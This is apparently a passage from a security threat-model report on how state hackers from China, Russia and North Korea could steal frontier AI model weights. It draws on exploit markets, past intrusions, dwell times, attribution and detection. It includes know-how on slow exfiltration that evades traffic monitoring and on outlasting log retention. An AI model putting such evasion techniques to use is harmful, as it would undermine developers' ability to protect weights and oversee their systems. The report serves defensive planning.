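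The kit was excellent but old by the time the criminals got it. It worked only on versions of the iPhone's software up to December 2023, and it stopped if the owner had switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting. An AI company that requires staff to install updates promptly would have stopped this kit, but not the zero-days that the original customer may have had two years earlier.

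### What each tier can buy

With an OC3 budget of $1 million, an attacker could pay Crowdfense's list prices for a firewall exploit, a Linux exploit and a virtual machine escape, and have $300,000 left for everything else. The attacker could not afford a current zero-click phone chain without sharing one through a subscription. An attacker with an OC4 budget of $10 million could afford an iPhone chain, but it would use up at least half the budget.

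Money is less useful for top-tier attackers. An OC5 budget of $1 billion is 33 times the $30 million that Crowdfense set aside for its whole 2024 programme. Other brokers sell exploits too, but a state that wanted a large private supply would probably have to find many of the flaws itself.

A mid-level state can therefore buy tools of nearly OC4 quality against phones and laptops. A rich company can buy less, because the best vendors refuse private customers and the company's executives could go to prison. Even for a state, these tools are only part of an OC4 operation. A researcher's phone may hold login codes, private messages or a recording of a meeting, so spyware is well suited to stealing algorithmic insights. The model weights are on guarded servers, and reaching them may take months of work by people who can move through a network unnoticed.

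Vendors don't sell the patience that a long operation requires. They can provide servers, but other customers may use the same infrastructure, so researchers who expose one customer may expose the rest. A vendor can also cut a customer off or refuse certain targets. NSO, for example, has long said that Pegasus can't target American phone numbers. If true, this would protect most employees of American AI developers. A buyer would also have to recruit its own insiders, and a subscription gives it no legal power to intercept communications or protect its hackers from arrest.

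## What do past state intrusions into technology companies show?

No AI company has publicly reported that a state broke in and copied a frontier model. The closest evidence comes from other technology companies, which hold source code, chip designs and cryptographic keys that a state could use for years. Enough detail is public about seven intrusions to compare them. Dwell time is the time from an intruder's entry until the intruder is discovered.

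| Intrusion | Way in | What the attackers took | Dwell time | Who noticed | Who blamed whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and others, disclosed 2010 | A zero-day in Internet Explorer | Source code and other intellectual property; some Gmail access | Probably months | Google | Google said the attack came from China |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unclear at SolarWinds; a tampered update for its customers | Emails and files from US agencies and companies, some Microsoft source code | More than a year at SolarWinds | FireEye, a customer | The US government blamed Russia |
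| NXP, 2017–2020 | Passwords from old leaks | Chip designs and mailboxes | About two and a half years | Investigators of a breach at an airline | Researchers blamed Chimera, a group they link to China |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Unknown | The key, then emails from 22 organisations | At least a month, perhaps two years | The US State Department | Microsoft and others linked the group Storm-0558 to China |
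| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023–2024 | A guessed password | Executives' emails, later some source code | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Microsoft named a group that the US government places in Russian intelligence |
| F5, 2023–2025 | F5's own exposed software | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | About 20 months | Unclear | F5 blamed a state; unnamed sources said China |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | An AI-driven testing tool | High-level access to cloud accounts | Unclear | Unclear | Microsoft and ConnectWise blamed a group aligned with China |

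This is a small sample, and some of the cases share an attacker. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian group that attacked SolarWinds. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, reports that Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group that had attacked Google. The seven cases may therefore involve only five groups.

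### How often the way in was ordinary

In three of the seven cases, the attackers got in by ordinary means. At NXP, a Dutch chip maker, they used passwords leaked from other websites, according to the newspaper NRC. Midnight Blizzard tried common passwords on Microsoft accounts until one worked on an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication.

F5 makes software that directs and protects internet traffic for 85 percent of the Fortune 500. According to Insurance Journal (2025), people briefed by the company told Bloomberg that F5 staff had left some of this software vulnerable and open to the internet, against the guidelines F5 gives its customers. F5 declined to comment, but its security chief later conceded in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven".

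Two other cases required more skill. The attack on Google used a zero-day, and SolarWinds' customers received malicious code inside a genuine update.

The theft of the Microsoft key is harder to classify because nine months later Microsoft still didn't know how Storm-0558 had obtained it. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and an attack with a quantum computer. The best lead is a 2021 intrusion into Microsoft's network through the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Storm-0558 had already compromised the device when Microsoft, unaware of this, gave the engineer a corporate login. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, but it gave the Board no specific evidence.

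Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 to sign the access tokens that let consumers into their email, and had meant to retire it in 2021. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the key also worked for organisations' email, so Storm-0558 could forge tokens for almost any mailbox in the service. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

The campaign that hit ConnectWise, an IT services provider, shows how little effort a group needs to try many targets. According to Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack*, the attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX, an open-source program that lets an AI model automate parts of a security test. They attacked hundreds of organisations, and although most attempts failed, many victims lost control of powerful cloud accounts.

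These cases support the Defense Science Board's view that strong attackers use the simplest method that works. Better passwords and prompt software updates might have blocked the initial break-ins at NXP, at F5 and through Microsoft's test account, but they might not have stopped the operations. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key, Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

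### Why attackers want source code

Attackers took source code in at least four of the seven cases. It can help them in several ways:

- **Finding new flaws.** An attacker who can read a program doesn't have to guess how it works from the outside. The hackers behind Brickstorm, the malware that intruders reportedly used at F5, search companies' private code for new zero-days, according to CyberScoop.
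- **Using flaws that the maker already knows about.** The F5 intruders also took information about flaws that the company hadn't yet fixed or disclosed, which gave them a head start on its customers.
- **Learning how logins work.** The group behind the Google attack looked for the code that controls account logins, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies keep their keys.
- **Tampering with the product.** SolarWinds' attackers altered its software before the company sent it to customers. Reviewers from two outside firms found no sign of this at F5, according to Claims Journal's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

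It is hard to prove that stolen code led to a particular later attack, because a zero-day carries no record of how its user found it. In October 2025, F5 said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in the stolen files. Code theft is still a serious risk for an AI developer, because its code may contain valuable algorithmic insights and may show an attacker which systems can reach the model weights.

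### How defenders notice an intruder

Outsiders raised the alarm in three of the five cases where it is clear who did. FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds' software, became suspicious when someone registered a new device to an employee's account. Investigators of a breach at Transavia, a Dutch airline, found a connection to NXP. The State Department's discovery of Storm-0558 is the best documented of the three, and it shows the usual steps:

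1. **The system keeps logs.** These are records of events such as logins, opened files and data transfers. The State Department had a log of access to its mailboxes because it paid for a premium Microsoft licence. Customers without that licence couldn't see this log.
2. **A rule picks out something unusual.** The department's staff had written their own rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", which set off several alerts on 16 June 2023.
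3. **Someone checks for an innocent explanation.** The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.
4. **Investigators look for the entry point and other victims.** Microsoft found 21 more affected organisations, but its logs normally went back only 30 days. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started before 15 May, the date Microsoft had published.

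Unusual data flows can also reveal an intruder. According to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a firewall normally contacts the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker, so regular traffic to any other address should be investigated. RAND similarly expected the theft of frontier models to be easier to spot because their size would make the transfer unusual.

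However, a patient intruder can spread a large transfer over a long time. Copying a two-terabyte model in one day would produce a noticeable jump in traffic. Over 393 days, the average time that Brickstorm went undetected, the same transfer would average only about 5 gigabytes a day. A developer that watches only for sudden jumps could miss this, so it also needs to limit the total data that can leave the servers holding the weights.

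Skilled attackers try to avoid detection and leave little evidence. Yoder and colleagues found Brickstorm malware on firewalls and similar devices, which are hard to monitor. The attackers often logged in with real passwords and sometimes deleted the malware when they had finished. At F5, the intruders did almost nothing for more than a year. One person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that attackers typically do this to outlast the victim's logs, which are expensive to keep.

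### What the dwell time figures leave out

The latest broad figures are from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). They cover breaches that Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated for the victims in 2025.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median dwell time, all cases | 14 days (11 in 2024) |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days |
| Average dwell time, Brickstorm | 393 days |
| Victim noticed first | 52% |
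| An outside organisation told the victim | 34% |
| The attacker told the victim | 14% |

The 14-day median is a poor guide to state espionage because it includes many criminal attacks. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases the victim first heard about the breach from the attacker. Excluding all cases that attackers announced, the share of victims who first heard from other outsiders rises from 34 to about 40 percent. Mandiant gives no separate notification figures for espionage.

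The espionage figure of 122 days also means that at least half of those intrusions lasted longer than the 90 days for which logs are normally kept. The record of the entry may be gone by the time the victim notices. The average Brickstorm intrusion lasted slightly longer than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, so even a developer that keeps logs for a year could lose the record of how an intrusion began.

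The figures also leave out victims who hired another firm, investigated the breach themselves or, most importantly, never noticed it. Suppose investigators find five intrusions, which lasted 10, 12, 14, 20 and 400 days. The median is 14 days. If four more undiscovered intrusions have already lasted longer than 400 days, the median for all nine is 400 days. Nobody knows how many undiscovered intrusions there are, so the published median can't show how quickly companies find state attackers in general.

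### How investigators name an attacker

Attribution means judging who carried out an attack. Investigators usually begin by grouping intrusions that look like the work of the same people. They need more evidence to link those intrusions to a country, and still more to name an agency.

The Brickstorm malware led investigators to suspect a group that Mandiant calls UNC5221, a "China-nexus espionage actor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But a tool is weak evidence by itself, since attackers can share, sell or steal it, as the Coruna iPhone kit showed. Servers and web addresses can provide a second link if a group uses them against several victims, but Yoder and colleagues found no such reuse in their Brickstorm samples.

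Other groups are less careful. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* that one group of Chinese-speaking spies controlled its malware from public GitHub pages, whose history exposed two years of its orders.

Intruders using the Brickstorm malware copied servers mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, but also in Singapore, Manila and Perth. Holidays can help narrow down the intruders' location. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, found that intruders at Taiwan's chip makers took time off on mainland Chinese holidays.

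An attacker's targets and behaviour can suggest that a state is responsible. Brickstorm's users read the email of people whose work matched China's economic and espionage interests. After an attack on two Greek ministries, the lack of a ransom demand or published files suggested espionage, according to Newmoney's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών και Δικαιοσύνης*. The theft of source code isn't enough to identify a state, however, because a criminal gang could also do it. For example, hackers recently used stolen logins to take code from Meta, according to *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026).

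Governments can also gather evidence by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and seizing servers. This may be the strongest evidence for naming the agency behind an intrusion, but outsiders usually can't check it.

Investigators then state how confident they are. A 2018 guide from the US Director of National Intelligence reserves high confidence for evidence that leaves no reasonable alternative. Low confidence means that most of the evidence points one way but important information is missing. Even careful investigators can disagree about whether two names refer to the same group. For example, other researchers have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as one group, while Google tracks them separately.

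An attacker can also plant false clues, which analysts call a false flag. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of the main clues, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Years of consistent targets, habits and mistakes are much harder to fake than tools or working hours, so attributions based on a long record deserve more trust.

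The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority said a Chinese group was probably behind the attack on the ministries, but warned that governments' use of contractors makes it hard to prove a state's direct involvement. A victim's own account also needs some caution, because being breached by a foreign state is less embarrassing than being breached by an amateur. CyberScoop reported that F5 called its attacker "highly sophisticated". That may well be true of what the attacker did once inside, but it doesn't fit how the attacker reportedly got in.

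### What silence about stolen weights implies

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked by 2024. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak was a known state intrusion, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights.

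The value of this silence as evidence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose that, before considering the silence, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen frontier weights. Suppose also that such a theft would have a 25 percent chance of becoming public by now. Both numbers are illustrative. There are two ways to end up with no report:

- A theft happened and stayed secret: 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225
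- No theft happened: 0.70

The probability of a theft, given that there is no report, is:

0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.70) ≈ 0.24

The silence lowers the estimate only from 30 to about 24 percent. Other assumptions give these results:

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting estimate 5% | Starting estimate 30% | Starting estimate 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.5% | 28% | 57% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 24% | 53% |
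| 50% | 2.6% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |

The absence of public reports is strong evidence against a theft only if thefts rarely stay secret. In most of the table, the starting estimate matters more, and it has to come from other evidence, such as what states want and how well developers defend themselves. Two unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. If so, neither could count on stopping an OC4 operation. But being vulnerable doesn't mean a company has been robbed, and the absence of reports never raises the estimate above its starting point.

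The 25 percent is the chance that a developer notices a theft multiplied by the chance that a noticed theft becomes public, for example 50 percent each. Some noticed thefts may stay secret because companies have legal or commercial reasons not to disclose them. F5 learned of its breach on 9 August 2025 but disclosed it on 15 October, after the US Justice Department had allowed a delay on national security grounds. The intruders left NXP's network in early 2020, but most of the details became public only in November 2023.

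A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against widespread model theft than against a single theft. If states had carried out ten thefts, each with an independent 25 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would still be secret would be about 6 percent. A lack of reports is also stronger evidence about older models than recent ones, because recent thefts have had less time to become public. If a theft from the past year had a 5 percent chance of being public already, the lack of reports would lower the estimated probability of such a theft from 30 percent to 29 percent.

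## What can China's state hackers do to AI developers?

Victims, researchers or unnamed sources blamed groups linked to China for five of the seven intrusions in the previous section. Security companies invent names for such groups because they rarely know exactly who is behind them. The hackers may be intelligence officers, soldiers or employees of private companies, and several groups could attack the same AI developer without coordinating.

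### Who does the hacking

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, runs most of the country's global cyber espionage, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). The ministry's provincial departments carry out much of this work with help from its 13th Bureau, whose staff test networks and build tools, according to Chen's (2022) testimony to the commission. The bureau also runs a national database of software flaws under its public name, the China Information Technology Evaluation Center.

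The regional offices seem to specialise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* gives the example of Shanghai's bureau, which targets the United States and its main Western allies, perhaps because so many Western companies have staff in the city. The division isn't strict, since American prosecutors have also tied attacks on US targets to the ministry's offices in Jiangsu, Hainan and Hubei.

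The military has its own hackers, whose main job is to help it win a war. They belonged to the Strategic Support Force until 19 April 2024, when a reorganisation created a separate Cyberspace Force. In *The hidden network*, Orange Cyberdefense expects the new force's work to overlap with that of the Information Support Force, another new branch. In 2022 the commission noted that the military could also mobilise civilian data centres, as well as militias of technical staff from telecoms companies, security firms and universities. Judging by these missions, the ministry is more likely to steal from an AI developer and the military is more likely to sabotage one.

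### What the contractor leaks show

The ministry often pays private companies to do its hacking. In February 2024 someone published several hundred internal files from one of them, i-Soon. *Tracking the hacking* reports that i-Soon's targets spanned 23 countries and included South Korean telephone logs and Taiwanese road-mapping data. It also describes evidence of arguments, disorganisation and failure within the company.

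In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They alleged that the company had worked for at least 43 state security and police bureaus and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They said it sometimes hacked a victim on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

Those prices exceed RAND's budget limit for an OC2 operation but are well below its limit for OC3. A provincial bureau that would never pay for a $10 million operation against an AI developer might still buy a researcher's mailbox for $75,000. If contractors also work on speculation, they could attack a developer that nobody in Beijing had chosen as a target.

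In November 2025 security researchers reported a second leak, of more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Chinese security company larger than i-Soon. The files reportedly covered hacking tools, a list of 80 foreign targets and three terabytes of South Korean call records. They were online only briefly, so outsiders have had less chance to check them than they had with the i-Soon files. Neither leak is a good guide to the best contractors, which may be better at keeping their own secrets.

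Kozy (2022) told the commission that the ministry tolerates contract hackers' crimes for profit as long as they supply the intelligence it wants. An intrusion that leads to a ransom demand may therefore still have had a state customer.

### The 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report product flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The companies may not share unpublished details with foreigners other than the product's maker. According to Lawfare, the reports pass through agencies linked to the Ministry of State Security. The commission found that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

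Makers usually need more than 48 hours to fix a flaw. Suppose a firewall maker takes 30 days to release an update and an AI company takes another 14 days to install it. The government would have known about the flaw for up to 42 days while the company was still vulnerable:

30 + 14 − 2 = 42 days

China's government has punished at least one company for being slow to report a software flaw. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many products use to keep logs, and told its American maintainers. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months for not promptly telling the ministry too.

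Hacking contests are another source of flaws. War on the Rocks distinguishes China's elite researchers, who find zero-days and compete in public, from the contracted hackers, who avoid attention. Researchers who would never break into a company can still supply exploits to hackers who do. According to Lawfare, i-Soon's employees believed that exploits from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest, reached contractors through provincial security agencies. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had used an iPhone exploit from the 2018 contest against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

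It is hard to measure how much the rule has helped Chinese hacking groups. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to their growing use of zero-days, but the groups were also becoming more skilled.

### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. The Cybersecurity Law of the same year requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies.

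Beijing argues that the intelligence law also protects people's rights and doesn't require companies to break other countries' laws. Critics reply that this matters little if a company can't challenge an order in an independent court. The critics have the stronger argument, because how safe a supplier is for foreign customers depends on whether it can refuse an order, and the duty of secrecy means those customers might never hear about one.

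For an AI developer, the laws matter most when a supplier has staff, servers or source code in China. They are not a reason to treat every Chinese employee as a spy, because a legal duty to help if asked does not show that anyone has been asked.

### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

Two campaigns show the range of China's state hacking. Salt Typhoon is a spying campaign, mainly against telecoms companies. In Volt Typhoon, according to American agencies, hackers have been preparing to disrupt essential services.

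| | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Telecoms networks around the world | American power, water, transport and communications |
| Duration | Since at least 2021 | At least five years at some victims, by early 2024 |
| Usual methods | Known flaws in routers and similar devices | Stolen logins and the victim's own software tools |
| Purpose | Intelligence | Disruption in a war or crisis |
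| Main risk to an AI developer | Spying on staff communications | Loss of power, cooling or network connections |

Doyle (2025) dates Salt Typhoon's activity to at least 2021. By August 2025, it had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) explains that the hackers focus on the large routers at the core of telecoms networks and use trusted connections to move into other networks. In the United States, they also reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The NSA linked the campaign to three Chinese companies that supply the Ministry of State Security and the military.

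As of August 2025, investigators had seen the hackers use only publicly known flaws, with no zero-days. Their skill lay in understanding telecoms equipment and staying in many networks at once. CISA (2025) and its partners describe the aim as persistent, long-term access.

A spy with access to a phone company's network could read login codes sent by text message, listen to unencrypted calls about research, or work out from call records who works with whom. Model weights don't normally cross the network in readable form. Encrypted apps protect the content of calls but don't hide every record of them. Kozy notes that the ministry has used data from earlier mass thefts, such as the personnel records of American government employees, to choose later targets. Call records could help it choose which researchers to pursue.

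Volt Typhoon's choice of victims is the main evidence of its purpose. A water utility has few secrets worth years of effort, but someone who can reach its controls could cut off a city's supply. The Daily Wire's *FBI Director Chris Wray Reveals the Massive Size of China's Hacking Program* reports that Wray, then director of the FBI, warned that China's hackers were preparing to cause "real-world harm" if China decided to strike. The campaign required more patience than Salt Typhoon because its access is useful only in a crisis.

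Hackers can use the same foothold for spying or sabotage, but an AI developer should plan for the two separately. Spying is continuous, while sabotage on this scale would probably come with a military conflict, for example over Taiwan, and would hit the developer along with everyone else on the same power grid. Volt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that China could disrupt the infrastructure a data centre depends on, but it provides almost no evidence about whether China could steal a model.

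China denies responsibility for both campaigns. A Chinese government agency claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. In April 2025, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the infrastructure attacks to American support for Taiwan. American officials took this as a tacit admission. The attribution doesn't depend on this second-hand report, because several governments have independently investigated the intrusions.

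### How much of the hacking of technology firms is Chinese?

The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks on technology firms from April 2025 to March 2026. It attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China, and 47 percent of state-sponsored interactive intrusions, in which an attacker works by hand inside the network, to one North Korean group, Famous Chollima. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because they are percentages of different sets of intrusions.

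CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the first calculation because its many cases would have skewed the results, according to TechInformed's *CrowdStrike China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* (2026). The group gets its members hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The 58 percent is therefore China's share of tech intrusions by state groups other than the busiest one.

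Criminals made 65 percent of all interactive intrusions. A rough combined estimate is possible if the other 35 percent were all state-sponsored and China's share of targeted intrusions also holds for interactive ones. CrowdStrike's own podcast supports the second assumption, since it applies the 58 percent to interactive intrusions. China's share of the total would then be:

0.35 × (1 − 0.47) × 0.585 ≈ 0.11

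| Attacker | Share of state cases, without Famous Chollima | Estimated share of all interactive intrusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals | – | 65% |
| Famous Chollima | – | 16% |
| China-linked groups | 58.5% | 11% |
| Other North Korean groups | 22% | 4% |
| Iran-linked groups | 14.6% | 3% |
| Russia-linked groups | 4.9% | 1% |

A technology firm that discovers an intruder is therefore much more likely to have found a criminal than a Chinese spy. But one theft of source code by a spy may do more damage than many failed extortion attempts.

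The underlying numbers may also be small. The four state percentages match 24, 9, 6 and 2 cases out of 41. Some larger totals fit too, but if there were only 41 cases, two more Russian intrusions would have doubled Russia's count.

CrowdStrike counts only what it detects, mostly at its own customers, and it sells protection against these attackers. Its figures could still understate China's share, because Chinese groups often hide on poorly monitored devices such as firewalls.

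The study is weaker evidence about AI. CrowdStrike claims in its press release headline that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build", but in its blog post it calls AI capabilities only "likely" a high-value target. Claims Journal reports in *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026) that the study covers makers of hardware, chips and software as well as IT services, and that CrowdStrike did not identify any targeted company.

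### Does China have 175,000 hackers?

In April 2023, while asking Congress for more money to fight cyber threats, FBI Director Christopher Wray said Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber personnel by at least 50 to 1 even if all its cyber agents and analysts worked only on China (Warminsky, *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*). Wray gave no total, and nobody has published a count behind the ratio. RAND, citing his testimony, wrote that he had "implied" a workforce of more than 175,000. At 50 to 1, that figure requires the FBI to have had about 3,500 cyber staff.

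Other ways of counting the FBI's staff give very different results:

| FBI staff counted | Number | Chinese hackers at 50 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-trained agents, without analysts | 800 | 40,000 |
| The number implied by RAND's figure | 3,500 | 175,000 |
| All staff working on cyber in 2023 | 5,070 | 253,500 |

The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes US More Vulnerable on Cyber* quotes an FBI official giving the first number as "more than 800". The last number is from the FBI's *Summary of Requirements* (2024) and is in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one.

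The ratio is also uncertain. Wray didn't explain who counts as a hacker, so the total might include police who monitor Chinese networks, contractors who write tools, or criminals. He was also asking for a larger budget, which gave him a reason to choose a striking comparison. The claim is reasonable evidence that China's programme is very large, but a threat model shouldn't treat 175,000 as a measurement.

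### Where China belongs on RAND's scale

China is almost certainly among the powers that RAND expects to run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and a handful of OC5 operations. A hundred full-size OC4 operations would need 10,000 people, which is a quarter of the lowest estimate above and about 6 percent of 175,000, so the uncertainty about the total matters less than it seems. China is more likely to run short of excellent teams than of hackers.

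The system also produces smaller operations. An i-Soon employee breaking into one mailbox might be working at OC3, even when the customer is a state. Salt Typhoon was an enormous campaign, but breaking into any one phone company through a known flaw may not have needed OC5 resources.

Having so many bureaus could also mean repeated attempts. If five of them each ordered an OC4 operation against the same developer, and each had the 10 percent chance of success assumed in the earlier worked example, the chance of at least one success would be:

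1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

The real figure would probably be lower, because the attempts wouldn't be fully independent. But a developer's success against one Chinese group doesn't mean that the others have lost interest.

### Known attacks on frontier AI companies

The best-documented attempt was a simple phishing campaign. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and emailed malware to OpenAI employees' work and personal accounts. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached the work accounts. In May 2024 Proofpoint, an email security company, had described a similar campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one American AI organisation. It could not confidently tie that campaign to a particular state's goals.

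Some other accusations involve no known break-in at the developer. The distillation campaigns used ordinary accounts, and the Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to attack other organisations.

There is no confirmed theft of frontier weights, and outsiders don't know how many serious attempts Chinese state hackers have made, whether any reached a developer's research systems, or whether Beijing has made a particular AI company one of its few OC5 targets. American intelligence agencies may know more, but they have good reasons not to reveal how they know it.

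When CrowdStrike published its study, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and fights it "in accordance with the law", and rejected "vilification and smears". China would probably say this whether or not an accusation was true, so the denial is weak evidence of innocence.

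## Which other governments could attack AI developers?

Russia, North Korea and Iran also hack technology companies, and several friendly governments have done so. Most of these countries have far fewer advanced AI chips than China, but running a stolen model on a small scale doesn't take many. A two-terabyte model needs 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, so four servers of eight chips would be enough. At roughly $300,000 each, the servers would cost about $1.2 million.

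Any of these governments could find that money and could probably smuggle in the servers. Four servers could support a small team but would be of little use for training a better model.

### Russia

Three agencies do most of Russia's hacking. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, specialises in covert, long-term spying, and the US government blames it for the SolarWinds intrusion. The GRU, the military intelligence agency, also carries out sabotage. Its hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 they released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

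The FSB, the domestic security service, also spies abroad, but it has special advantages inside Russia. In 2025 Microsoft reported that an FSB group had used its access to Russian internet providers to plant malware on devices at foreign embassies in Moscow. An AI researcher who took a work laptop to Moscow would face the same danger.

The SVR is probably the most likely of the three to steal from an AI company. It could want the weights, but the SolarWinds attack suggests it might also want to get into a supplier to reach its customers. AI coding agents now work inside many companies' systems, so a spy who could tamper with such a product might reach every company that uses it. CoinGeek (2026) reports CrowdStrike's inference that Russian and Iranian hackers probably attack American technology firms to prepare later intelligence operations and to help their countries' technology industries.

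In March 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting accounts on commercial messaging apps. Private conversations in such accounts could reveal algorithmic insights without any intrusion into a developer's servers.

Russia would struggle to use stolen weights widely because Western sanctions have prevented it from buying advanced chips openly since 2022. It could still give a model to its hackers or propagandists. It might also trade the weights to China, which has the chips to use them, although there is no public evidence of such a deal.

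### North Korea

North Korea has the weakest economy of the three but some of the most successful hackers. Most of the best work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments that monitor sanctions. The Bureau's units have different jobs:

- The 110 Research Institute steals cryptocurrency. Its hackers also attacked Sony Pictures in 2014.
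- The 63 Research Center mostly spies on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers.
- Office 970 includes Andariel, a group whose members extorted five American hospitals and medical providers.

The eleven governments think North Korea's cyber programme is approaching the sophistication of China's and Russia's, and they describe North Korea as highly willing to take risks. Much of their evidence is secret and all of them oppose North Korea, but its record of thefts supports their assessment. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That would pay for 40 to 80 full-size OC4 operations if North Korea spent the money on nothing else.

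On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. The first freezes came about 54 minutes after the money began to move. Binance said the attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to reach a system that could submit withdrawals, according to TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026).

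The theft of $1.46 billion from Bybit, another exchange, in 2025 also began with a laptop, which belonged to a software developer at an outside supplier (Fortune, 2026). An AI developer has engineers and suppliers with similar access, so a hacker who took over one of their laptops might get close to the weights. However, copying two terabytes of weights unnoticed would be harder than approving a transfer of funds.

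Chainalysis blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, part of the 110 Research Institute, because of how the money moved in the first hours. The FBI agreed two days after the theft. President Trump then told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The FBI's judgement deserves more weight than Trump's remark because private investigators reached the same conclusion and the FBI has followed this group for years.

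The latest totals come from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The 2025 figure comes from the US State Department, as reported in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

| Period | Cryptocurrency stolen | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
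| 2025 | More than $2 billion | Global Sanctions |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2017 to 30 October 2026 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |

The Binance theft accounts for about 86 percent of the 2026 figure and half of the total since 2017. Before it, North Korea had stolen less than in the previous year, with about $643 million in the first half of 2026 compared with $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). One successful operation can therefore reverse the apparent trend.

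The totals also differ by source. Chainalysis's total had reached $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026), while TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion.

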